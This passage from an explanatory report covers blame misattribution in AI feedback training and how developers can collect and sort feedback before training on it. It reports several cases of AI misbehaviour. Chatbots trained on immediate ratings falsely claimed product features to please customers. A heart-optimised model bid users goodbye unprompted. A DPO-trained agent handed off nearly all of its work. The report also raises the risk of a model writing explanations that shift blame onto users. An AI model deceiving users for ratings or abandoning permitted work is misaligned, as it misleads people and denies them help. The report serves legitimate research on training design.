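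A model might also defer without seeking approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told four models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. In open models, removing a small set of the weights that supported deference also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. This suggests that the models partly treat a user's claim as evidence and rely on it too much. Training could still have created that habit, which may persist when there is no one to please.

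The explanations make different predictions, which a developer can check with the test plan:

| Possible cause | When the behaviour should appear | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| False blame | After training on user feedback | Kinds of work in which users often cause failures, even when the request is sound |
| Agreeable raters | After training on ratings | Conversations in which the user states a belief, whether or not any task fails |
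| Demonstrations | Before training on ratings | Situations that resemble the examples |
| Safety rules | After training on the rules | Topics the rules cover, such as health and law |

An agent is right to ask more questions where users make more mistakes, so extra questions alone are not evidence of false blame. The test should therefore use sound requests that the agent can verify from the files. If the agent still asks more about accounting code than about web pages, and users cause more failures in accounting, false blame becomes a more plausible explanation, provided the agent is similarly accurate on both kinds of work. Otherwise, the extra questions may reflect real difficulty.

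None of these studies isolates the effect of false blame. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for error while holding the rest of the training nearly constant, but they penalized only answers that were actually wrong. Composer learned from real users, but its developers haven't separated unfair reactions from fair ones. Yuan's simulation flipped ratings and lowered the models' confidence, but the flips were random rather than caused by a user's mistakes.

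The paired design that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used for grading rules would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could start three copies of one agent from the same point and train them on the same tasks with simulated users, who make a mistake in 20% of requests. The mistakes should be ones that the agent can't detect and that no question would reveal, so that the best behaviour is the same for all three copies. As in Meta's logs, questions would go unrated. The copies would differ only in their ratings:

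- The first gets the rating its work deserves, even when the user's mistake ruins the result.
- The second gets a thumbs-down for every result that a user's mistake ruins.
- The third gets as many undeserved thumbs-downs as the second, but on randomly chosen replies.

If the second copy asks more needless questions or finishes less work than the third, the difference comes from where blame is placed, not just from the number of bad ratings. The researcher could then vary the share of mistaken requests from 0 to 40% to see whether the effect grows as the share rises, and repeat the experiment with raters who favour agreement. The effect may be small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed 3,328 test messages per copy to measure an average difference of about 3 points, and a single pair of training runs could differ by that much by chance.

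## Collecting feedback that shows the cause of a failure

A thumbs-down alone doesn't show who caused a failure, but a better form or log can capture some of the evidence while the user still remembers what happened. The main design choices are:

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the response and the outcome separately | Users can call the result bad and the model's work good | Knowing the outcome still colours the rating of the response |
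| Ask what went wrong before asking for a score | Users think about the cause before they assign blame | It takes longer, and users may guess |
| Let users mark their own request as unclear | It gives direct evidence of a user-caused failure | Users may not notice the problem or admit it |
| Record edits and takeovers | It finds human rescues without asking anyone | It doesn't capture why the user stepped in |
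| Ask again once the result is known | It catches faults that nobody could see at first | A bad result can make a reasonable answer look careless |

### Why users give poor feedback

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about working with chatbots, 11 of whom had used them for complex tasks such as coding and research. They identified four barriers to good feedback:

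- **Common ground:** the model loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts a new chat.
- **Verifiability:** checking the model's claims is hard work, so users skip it.
- **Communication:** users can't put the fault into words.
- **Informativeness:** users give too little detail, often by just sending the same prompt again.

Six of the 16 users described accepting a poor reply and finishing the work themselves. One said this was "faster" than having "to keep prompting". These human rescues don't appear in a chat log unless the product also records what the user does with the reply. Most of the inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

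In a second study, 20 people did two writing tasks that drew on their own experience, such as a fellowship application. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, in random order. FeedbackGPT was a similar chat program with added aids. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel in which the model asked questions about vague feedback. The researchers then coded every message in which a participant tried to correct or guide the model:

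| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Specified what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The two systems made mistakes at similar rates, so a better model doesn't explain the gains. Some of the extra length may be quoted text, because FeedbackGPT attached the highlighted passage to each comment. Participants rated their productivity and the finished text about the same with both systems. The aids also took effort, and nine of the 20 participants felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. These were volunteers in an hour-long study, so everyday users would probably use the aids less.

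Specific feedback can still blame the wrong party. "The rounding belongs in `checkout.py`" specifies exactly what to change but not who chose `ledger.py`. One of FeedbackGPT's aids, an "Explanation" button, addresses the cause by asking the model which instructions it prioritised and how it interpreted them. Sharma and colleagues meant this to help users work out whether a poor result came from their own feedback, the model's reasoning or both, but they didn't test whether users got the answer right.

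In the shop, an explanation such as "I edited `ledger.py` because you named it" might remind the developer of the slip. But if ratings also train the model, it could learn to write explanations that shift blame to the user. Showing the user's original request, copied from the log, would be safer.

### Asking for a reason

Uber already requires passengers who give a driver four stars or fewer to pick a reason from a list, as its *Ratings, rider feedback, and what it means* (2019) explains. If the reason is outside the driver's control, such as heavy traffic or a payment problem, Uber leaves the score out of the driver's average. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023) adds price, bad maps and mechanical faults to these exclusions.

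The design has two gaps that a developer of AI models should avoid. First, passengers who give five stars don't have to explain anything, so they can skip the question by choosing a higher score. A developer who used the same form for a model would also never learn about the times a person fixed the model's mistake, because those usually end in good ratings. Second, passengers choose the reason after the score, when they have already decided how much to blame the driver.

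Asking for the reason before the score might produce fairer scores, but the evidence is indirect. Ren's three reflection questions halved students' self-serving bias, though students responded to them before settling on an answer, not before assigning blame.

Uber's examples mostly concern third parties or the app. A form for joint work also needs an option for the rater's own mistake, and "My request left something out" is probably easier to choose than "I made an error". Several of Sharma's interviewees freely admitted this kind of problem, and one said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". People may be less open just after a failure, when admitting the problem means excusing the model.

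### Asking again when the result is known

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks users to rate a chat on a topic such as travel or shopping just after it ends. If the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation, it asks whether the chat influenced the user's decision and whether they would now rate the chat differently. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 conversations and gave 71 second ratings. When participants changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them.

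Eight people are too few to show how common such changes are, and a booking email doesn't prove that the user followed the model's advice. In coding, there are clearer moments to ask users again, such as when they first run the program or remove the agent's edit.

Collecting ratings later can also change what a model learns. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots that had information on the features of three products and advised customers who didn't have it. If a customer who needs the cheapest 8K television rates the chat before buying, the chatbot can get a high rating by falsely claiming that a cheap set has 8K.

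One remedy, hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. A language model simulates what the customer would buy and how the purchase would turn out, and the rater then judges the chat knowing that outcome. The outcome depends on the product's real features, so the chatbot can't improve it by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. An unsuitable product scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. In one simulated comparison, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases averaged −0.71. A chatbot trained on ratings given with hindsight reached 0.41 for satisfaction, but its customers' purchases averaged 0.18.

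They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the chat before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who chose to return the product | 64% | 23% |

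Only the second ratings, made with hindsight, could distinguish a misleading chatbot from an honest one. But hindsight is limited to what the rater sees. People who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they wouldn't know to blame a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

Buyers also learned only about the product they chose. In one reported failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight named only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and, unaware of the cheaper one, would have had no reason to complain.

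The customers in these tests had a clear requirement, so a bad purchase could usually be traced to what the chatbot told them. In the shop example, hindsight makes the feedback less accurate instead. Before running the program, the developer would probably rate the faithful edit of `ledger.py` highly, and that would be fair. After the crash, the developer wrongly blames the edit.

### How a known outcome distorts judgment

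People also judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, a tendency called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) found it in judgments of medical decisions and gambles, even though the raters knew they had all the information the decision-maker had.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of these experiments with 692 people. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition could expect to live to 65, or to 70 after an operation that killed 8% of patients. On those figures, the operation offered an average of 13.8 more years (92% of 15) instead of 10, so choosing it was reasonable. Participants learned that the operation had succeeded or failed, then rated the decision from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

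Telling raters to ignore the outcome may not be enough. Most participants thought outcomes should count, but even the 44 who thought they shouldn't gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

Expertise doesn't remove the bias either. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave experienced anaesthetists pairs of cases that differed only in how badly the patient was harmed. The anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was severe. A developer who hires expert programmers to review failed agent sessions should expect a similar bias.

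Like misclicks, failures that nobody could foresee do limited harm in training, as long as users react equally strongly to success and failure. The experiments by Baron and Hershey and by Aiyer and colleagues can't settle whether they do, because neither study included a version without an outcome. The gap could come from harshness after failures, generosity after successes, or both.

The best protection against misattributed blame is to have users rate the response before they know the outcome, and to keep that rating alongside the later one. A good first rating followed by a bad result suggests that either the model's work had a hidden fault or the user made a mistake. A bad first rating followed by a good result may mean that the user made up for a poor response.

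### What Meta gained and lost with love reactions

Answering all these questions takes users time, so a developer may prefer to train on a reaction that people already give. Meta tried this with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* says Meta chose these "love reactions" because they were clearly positive, numerous enough to train on, and linked to continued use. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

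A reward model trained on the hearts predicted well which chatbot versions would receive more of them. Meta then trained three versions of a Llama model, with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts:

| | No weight | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
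| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart to begin with, so the high weight produced about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, along with about 2,080 more replies containing "bye". Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't asked to leave.

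Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question. Some were only polite offers of more help, so losing them may not matter, but a model that learns to end conversations has fewer chances to discover a mistake in the request. The reward model also penalised some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

Meta's researchers note that feedback on a conversation may reflect the user's prompts or earlier replies as well as the last response. To see how much this matters, they kept only one answer from each pair in a public dataset where people had compared two answers to the same prompt. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers.

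That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the effect of a bad prompt largely cancels out in such comparisons. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn from fairly labeled single answers, but it doesn't test learning from answers that were marked down for the user's mistake.

### A short form for the coding agent

A form for the shop developer could have four questions:

| When | Question | Possible answers |
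|---|---|---|
| Before the code runs | Did the agent do what you asked? | Yes; partly; no |
| After the first run | Does it work? | Yes; yes, after I fixed or redirected it; no |
| If it failed or needed fixing | What would have prevented the problem? Choose all that apply. | A different request from me; a question from the agent; better work by the agent; something else; I don't know |
| Last | Given what the agent could see, how good was its work? | 1 to 5 |

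The third question is a but-for test in plain words, and it allows several answers because both parties may have contributed. The last question draws attention to what the agent knew. Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that outcome bias shrinks when raters first consider the decision-maker's intentions, and reminding them what the agent knew might have a similar effect.

Alongside the answers, the product should save the original request, the files the agent opened, its last version of the code and every later change by the user. In three versions of the shop example, the answers and the log might look like this:

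| Case | The developer's answers | What the log adds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer names the wrong file, with no warning in it | The agent did as asked; the code doesn't work; a different request would have helped | The request names `ledger.py`, and the program runs once the rounding is in `checkout.py` |
| The same, but `ledger.py` opens with a warning comment | The same | The agent read the comment before making the edit |
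| The agent's edit mishandles refunds, and the developer fixes it | The agent partly did as asked; the code works after a fix; better work would have helped | The developer rewrote the refund code by hand |

In the first case, the answers and the log both suggest that the request caused the failure. In the second, the developer may never have seen the comment, so anyone relying on the answers alone would excuse the agent. In the third, the answers and the log both show that a human rescued the work.

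Developers can still give a wrong answer on the form. One who doesn't realise that `ledger.py` was the wrong file will probably choose "better work by the agent", and one who does may choose it anyway. The answers are therefore only evidence to compare with the log.

Few people will answer four questions after every edit. The agent's developer could ask most users only whether the code works and show the full form in a small random share of sessions. If 2,500 users see the form and 10% complete it, the developer gets 250 completed forms. That is too few to train a model on, but enough for a rough check of how often users who give a thumbs-down also admit that their request was wrong. As with ratings, the developer should compare the logs of people who answer with those of people who don't.

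The developer also needs to test the form. They could give volunteers tasks with one planted fault and count how often they identify the right source. The fault would be in the written request for half of the volunteers and in the agent's work for the other half.

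## Sorting failures by cause before training on them

Some of the failures in user feedback will have causes other than the model, however carefully a developer collects it. The developer can sort the failures first and train only on those the model could have avoided. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service. Keeta's customer-service agent handles refunds, missing items and late orders in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4, the model that powered the agent, with its own smaller model, CARE-31B, which would keep learning from its failures with real customers.

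The team decided against using customers' star ratings as a training reward. Most customers never leave one, and those who do may be reacting to a late courier, the refund policy or the food. Training on those ratings would penalise the model for problems it didn't cause.

### From a suspicious conversation to a confirmed failure

CARE starts with a fixed set of finished conversations and the evidence for each, including the dialogue, the tool results, the order's state and the applicable rules. It hides the model's identity and any earlier quality scores from the judges, because a judge shown another system's failing score might copy it. A frontier model from outside the company does the judging, so CARE-31B never grades itself.

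A first pass gives each conversation a suspicion score. Low satisfaction, a long conversation or repeated requests for a human can raise the score, but they can't establish a failure. The screener treats a case as strong only if it finds a visible fault and the places in the record that show it. Full analysis takes a lot of resources, so CARE analyses the most suspicious conversations, some borderline ones, and some that scored low or belong to rare types. The low-scoring conversations may reveal faults that no customer complained about.

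An analyst model then records what the customer wanted, what the agent did and any rules it broke, citing evidence for each conclusion. A separate reviewer challenges this record and returns a verdict of "bad", "expected" or "inconclusive". Only a bad verdict with complete evidence and one identified faulty turn counts as a confirmed failure, and doubtful cases never reach training. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends confirming that the agent failed before looking for the step that caused the failure.

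In one refund conversation from Saudi Arabia, the agent followed its rules but appeared to have failed. The customer had cancelled an order because the courier was late, and complained over several messages that the money hadn't come back. The agent never gave a refund status, and the order card on the screen belonged to a different merchant. The inspection took 26 minutes. The first review rejected the analysis, but after a correction, the second concluded that the agent had behaved correctly. The order lookup tool had returned no order number, and in that situation the rules only allow the agent to ask the customer to pick the order. The card was just the order picker's first suggestion. A one-star rating would have wrongly blamed the model, although the customer had done nothing wrong either.

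### Finding the cause and repairing the first error

Once CARE has confirmed a failure, it looks for the cause and sends the case to whoever can fix it:

| Cause | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same wrong decision recurs with the same information and working tools | Repair the decision and train on it |
| Instructions | A rule or prompt is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Staff revise it |
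| Tool or surrounding software | A tool call has the wrong format or goes to the wrong place | Engineers fix it |
| Judge | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Discard the label and recalibrate the judge |
| Infrastructure | A time-out, a missing file or a failed write | Restore the service and record no verdict on quality |

When it can, CARE uses counterfactual replay, changing the model, the instructions or the tools one at a time. If replay doesn't identify a single cause, CARE keeps the label "several causes" or "unknown". Jiang and colleagues want to avoid teaching the model to work around a broken tool.

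For a model failure, CARE finds the first decision that was unacceptable given the information the model had, and cuts the conversation there. Later messages are left out of the training input because the model didn't have them when it made the mistake. If the first fault lies in a tool, the case goes to the engineers even when the model also made mistakes later, because those decisions were based on bad information.

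GPT-5.6 Sol then writes the smallest change that would make the faulty decision acceptable, and an independent verifier checks it. The repair must follow the rules in force on the day of the failure and use only facts the agent had at the time, even though GPT-5.6 Sol has a diagnosis written with hindsight. For example, if a status tool returned only "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared, the repair can remove that unsupported claim but can't add an order status that emerged later.

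A second refund conversation shows how several causes can combine in one failure. The customer had paid for an order that was never confirmed, and named the merchant. The look-up tool returned another merchant's order, delivered three days earlier, and the agent reported on that one. When the customer corrected the agent, it acknowledged the correction but displayed a card for the same wrong order. This time the customer clicked "confirm" and typed "Yes". The agent then cited that confirmation as its reason for referring the customer to a specialist, without ever having checked the right order.

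The reviewer confirmed the failure and identified the agent's first report on the wrong order as the first faulty turn. The tool had returned the wrong order by then, but the customer had just named the right merchant, so the agent could have noticed the mismatch. Jiang and colleagues leave it to the attribution step to decide whether the agent was at fault, and they don't report the result.

The customer's click was also a mistake, and the attribution table has no row for it. Without the click, the conversation might still have failed, because the agent had already gone back to the wrong order after a plain correction. The click also came late, and the agent had invited it. In other conversations, though, the user's error comes first and causes most of the harm.

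### Learning from a repair without copying it

CARE doesn't train the model to reproduce the repaired text. The model writes a fresh answer at the point where it failed, and a frozen copy of the same model reads that answer as well. The copy also gets the diagnosis and the repair, so it can judge what should have come next. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. For each token, the loss is

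$$\ell=\max\left(0,\;\sum_{v} q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the informed copy's, and the sum runs over the copy's 32 most likely tokens.

Suppose the next token decides whether the agent asks which order the customer means or reuses the old one. The copy gives these options probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the model gives them 30% and 70%. The loss is 0.9 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln(1/7), or about 0.79, and training makes the agent more likely to ask. Where the diagnosis doesn't change the probabilities, the loss is zero, so the rest of the model's behaviour stays roughly the same.

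CARE also limits near-identical repairs, usually keeping at most two for each situation in which customers repeatedly ask for a human, so that a few common complaints can't dominate the update.

### Results over five rounds

Jiang and colleagues ran every version of CARE-31B on the same 559 simulated cases, then inspected the conversations for faults. They also split live traffic between the model and GPT-5.4 and compared their shares of four- and five-star ratings.

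| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Live satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| After round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| After round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| After round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| After round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| After round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
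| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

The last two differences in satisfaction are not statistically significant, so the model caught up with GPT-5.4 but didn't clearly surpass it. The final bad-case rate is 11 out of 559 conversations, and the true rate may be higher because CARE counts only the faults it can confirm. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, which may explain some of the fall in bad cases. The satisfaction comparison is still fair because GPT-5.4 got the same changes.

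These results don't show how much the attribution step contributed. The paper's ablations (experiments that change one part of a system at a time) compare ways of learning from the repairs, and none of them removes attribution. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how accurate the attribution step is, and they acknowledge that its errors pass into training.

The team could run the missing experiment fairly simply by training two copies of the same model version on the same number of repairs. The first copy's repairs would come only from failures attributed to the model, and the second's from a random mix of all confirmed failures, each treated as the model's fault. If the second copy did as well as the first, the sorting would not be worth the effort.

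### Preference training on the same repairs

Jiang and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference training could use the repairs. Starting from the fourth-round model and the same 280 repairs, they applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with the repair as the preferred answer and the original mistake as the rejected one. The trained model handed customers to human staff in its first reply and passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, down from 95.2% before training. A third copy, trained to imitate the repairs, issued tool calls without stopping, and the team abandoned it.

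False blame didn't make this agent refuse work after training on complaints, though a developer might well suspect it did. CARE had already attributed these failures to the model. Even if some of those attributions were wrong, an agent trained on the same 280 repairs with self-distillation still passed 94.1% of cases.

Jiang and colleagues think the fixed texts caused the problem, because a few hundred examples pull the whole model towards particular wordings and nothing keeps its other behaviour from changing. Imitation had worked well in the model's initial training, which used about fifty times as much data. When an agent starts handing everything over after training on a small batch of feedback, the developer should therefore check the training method as well as the ratings.

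The collapsed model even had a lower bad-case rate than the one Keeta deployed, 1.88% against 1.97%, because an agent that hands over at once has few chances to break a rule. CARE avoids being fooled by this because it averages the pass rate with the share of conversations that have no confirmed fault:

$$\text{DPO: }\frac{15.1+98.12}{2}\approx 56.6 \qquad\qquad \text{self-distillation: }\frac{94.1+98.03}{2}\approx 96.1$$

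### Adding a route for user errors

CARE probably already excludes some user-caused failures, because it counts a decision as wrong only if it was unacceptable given what the model had seen. In the original shop example, editing `ledger.py` as requested was acceptable, so a reviewer would probably return "expected" and the developer's thumbs-down would not reach training. The same thumbs-down would have passed a filter that keeps every complaint other users would share.

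CARE uses "expected" verdicts to teach its screener which conversations are harmless. If user-caused failures get that verdict, the screener may learn to ignore similar conversations in which the agent should have caught the user's mistake. Keeta would also have no count of how often customers' errors cause failures, so it would have less reason to redesign a confusing order card.

Adding a "user error: don't train" row would make things worse if it followed the rule for tools, which classifies each failure by its first fault, whatever the model did later. The row would then exclude from training every failure that began with a bad request, including the one in which the coding agent read the warning comment in `ledger.py` and made the edit anyway.

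*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use tools while talking to a user, describes two ways agents mishandle bad requests. Some don't notice that a request is incomplete or impossible, and carry on. Others notice the problem but invent the missing details instead of asking. In both cases the agent still needs training, even though the request was bad.

A developer therefore needs more than one route for failures that involve the user:

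| What the record shows | In the shop | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The model had no sign of the error, and a question wasn't worth its cost | The developer names the wrong file, which contains no warning | Leave the rating out of training, but count the case |
| The model could have caught the error | The agent reads the warning comment and edits the file anyway | Train on a repair at the first decision after the warning |
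| The model pointed out the problem and the user went ahead | The developer tells the agent to ignore the comment | Don't penalise the edit; keep the warning as a good example |
| The user changed the goal | The developer decides against rounding after all | Record no failure |
| The evidence doesn't settle it | The log doesn't show which files the agent opened | Hold the case back |

The second route needs the same limit on hindsight as CARE's other repairs. After reading the comment, the agent could ask whether the developer wants rounded figures in the accounts. It could suggest `checkout.py` only if it had already seen that file or could easily have looked. A repair that goes directly to the right file would train the model to guess what users mean but haven't said.

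The first route can easily excuse too many failures. In the earlier calculation of when a model should ask, excusing every user-caused failure raised the threshold from an 11% chance of a user error to 25%. The narrower rule excuses the model only if asking wasn't worthwhile before the outcome was known, so the model still has a reason to ask when the chance of a user error is between 11% and 25%.

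Existing tests offer workable definitions for sorting failures by cause. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, separates the customers' harmless slips from critical ones that can stop even a correct agent from succeeding, such as contradictory demands and invented account details. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, has one category for requests that lack necessary information and another for requests the agent misunderstood. A complaint such as "that's not what I wanted" fits either, so whoever sorts the failures has to check the original request.

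The sorter also has to know what the user was trying to do. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, checks whether the simulated caller left out necessary information or hung up too early, since the agent shouldn't be penalized for that. It can check this because the test's designers wrote the caller's goal. In a live product, the goal may appear only in the complaint or in the answers to a feedback form. A sorter can use that information to work out the cause, as long as the repair doesn't use it.

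The number of cases that would take these routes is uncertain, and tests with simulated users are a poor guide. In *τ-Knowledge*, only 4 of 194 conversations contained a critical user error. But *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulated users with 483 sessions in which real people worked with an airline and retail agent, and found that existing simulators don't reproduce the success rates and failure patterns seen with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries worked through retail tasks with an agent, and the failures again differed in kind from those seen with simulated users. Both studies gave people set tasks, and customers with their own problems may make fewer mistakes about what they want, or may describe it less clearly.

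A "user error" label can also hide a model's failure to understand some of its users. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A sorter that mistakes unfamiliar wording for an unclear request would blame more of the second group's failures on the user, and the model would get less training on the conversations it handles worst. Developers should compare how often the label appears in different groups of users and read a sample of cases from the groups where it is most common.

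### Whether an AI judge can do the sorting

CARE relies on a language model to decide who or what caused each failure. The standard test of this ability comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Three experts reviewed failed runs from 127 multi-agent AI systems and marked the agent and step responsible. The correct answer was the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their own first answers, so their labels involve some judgment.

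GPT-4o identified the responsible agent correctly only 53.5% of the time, even with its best method, reading the whole log at once. It identified the right step only 14.2% of the time, not far above chance, and it did best there by reading the log one step at a time. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and in the longest ones, with 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the right step.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on logs from the same benchmark: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.

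| Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Newer models, short logs (about 9 steps) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Newer models, long logs (about 29 steps) | 57–82% | 25–39% |

The percentages for the long logs imply that there were only 28, so the differences between the newer models could be luck. The gap in accuracy between naming the agent and naming the step is more reliable, and it is a problem for systems like CARE, which must cut the conversation at exactly the right step. In tests reported by *DeFA* (2026), a judge that read logs step by step found the exact step in 22–27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. A near miss is good enough for an engineer who reads the surrounding steps. But if CARE cuts one step too late, the original error stays in the training input, and if it cuts one step too early, it "repairs" a sound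 decision. CARE's verifier is meant to reject such repairs, but its accuracy is unknown.

Some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. *DeFA* notes that a newer version of the benchmark accepts several answers for some failures, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has its judges list every step that contributed instead of choosing one. Listing several steps suits joint work better, since a bad request and a careless edit can both be causes. To address hindsight, *CoLFA* (2026) shows the judge how the task ended but instructs it to assess each action by the information available at that step.

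A judge model's internal activity may also contain more information about a failure than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a small model's internal activity. On short logs, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time for one Qwen model, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking that model directly. The classifier learned from failures that people had labelled, so a developer would need such labels to use it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes a method that learns from failed runs without labels for each step, which would save many hours of expert work.

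All of these tests involve identifying which AI agent failed. None includes the user as a possible cause, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to deciding whether the user or the model caused a failure.

That choice is also harder because the user has usually already made an accusation. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested how accusations affect an AI auditor. Six agents each handled one link of a simulated supply chain, and Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five. Agents that noticed a problem reported what they had seen and where they thought it began. The auditor then had to name the faulty link.

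When GPT-4.1 Mini ran the chain, the auditor was right 26.0% of the time from the agents' reports and 63.9% of the time from the original documents. When the fault was a missing record, the GPT-4.1 Mini agents blamed the first link in 95% of cases, almost regardless of where the fault lay, and the auditor mostly repeated what they reported. When no agent had named the true link, the auditor was right only 4.1% of the time, far worse than guessing.

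Arslan then deleted the line that gave each agent's suspicion and left the rest of the report alone. Accuracy in those cases rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. In cases where an agent had named the true link, it fell from 70.5% to 55.7%, since the auditor had lost a good lead. If *w* is the share of cases in which the suspicion is wrong, deleting it pays off when

$$41.2\,w > 14.7\,(1-w) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w > 26\%$$

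The threshold was almost the same, at 25%, when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the chain. The misleading suspicions from GPT-4.1 Mini also lowered the accuracy of more capable auditors. GPT-5 was right 5.0% of the time with them and 28.1% without them, and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 13.5% of the time with them and 52.5% without them.

Like these reports, a user's complaint mixes facts with a theory about who is to blame. For example, "you broke the accounts" adds an accusation to the fact that the accounts no longer add up. If Arslan's result carries over to complaints, which nobody has tested, developers should remove the accusations when more than about a quarter of them are wrong. Complaints about sound work are a particular risk. In 7,996 runs with no fault and no alarm, the auditor blamed no link. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor wrongly blamed a link in 34% of runs with GPT-4.1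 Mini and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

An imperfect judge can still improve the training data. If users had given negative ratings to all 1,000 failures in the earlier example of a fallible judge, dropping the failures the judge marked as user-caused would cut the share of ratings that wrongly blame the AI from 30% to 14%, but it would also discard 140 fair complaints.

If the developer adds a second, equally accurate judge and keeps only the ratings that neither judge marks, 27 of the remaining 475 ratings are false blame, or about 6%. The developer has now lost 252 fair complaints, which may be acceptable for a method that can learn from 280 repairs. But the calculation assumes that the judges make independent mistakes. Two copies of one model will often make the same mistake on the same angry message, and in those cases the second copy adds little.

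Judges are most likely to disagree about vague requests and half-visible warnings, so dropping the cases they disagree on disproportionately removes those from which a model could learn when to ask. People should therefore label a sample of the dropped cases and put back the ones in which the model should have caught the user's mistake.

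## Calculating the model's share of a joint outcome

A developer who sorts failures by cause then either trains on each case or leaves it out. Another option is to keep every case and adjust the model's reward to reflect what its own work added. Researchers have developed several methods for this, mostly for teams of AI agents. The methods differ in how many outcomes they need besides the one that happened, which largely determines how many resources they take.

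### Comparing answers to the same request

The cheapest method is the one described earlier, which subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the others. If the model writes *N* answers to one request and answer *i* gets the score *R*ᵢ, its reward is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

This cancels blame that every answer would have drawn, but a live user normally sees only one answer.

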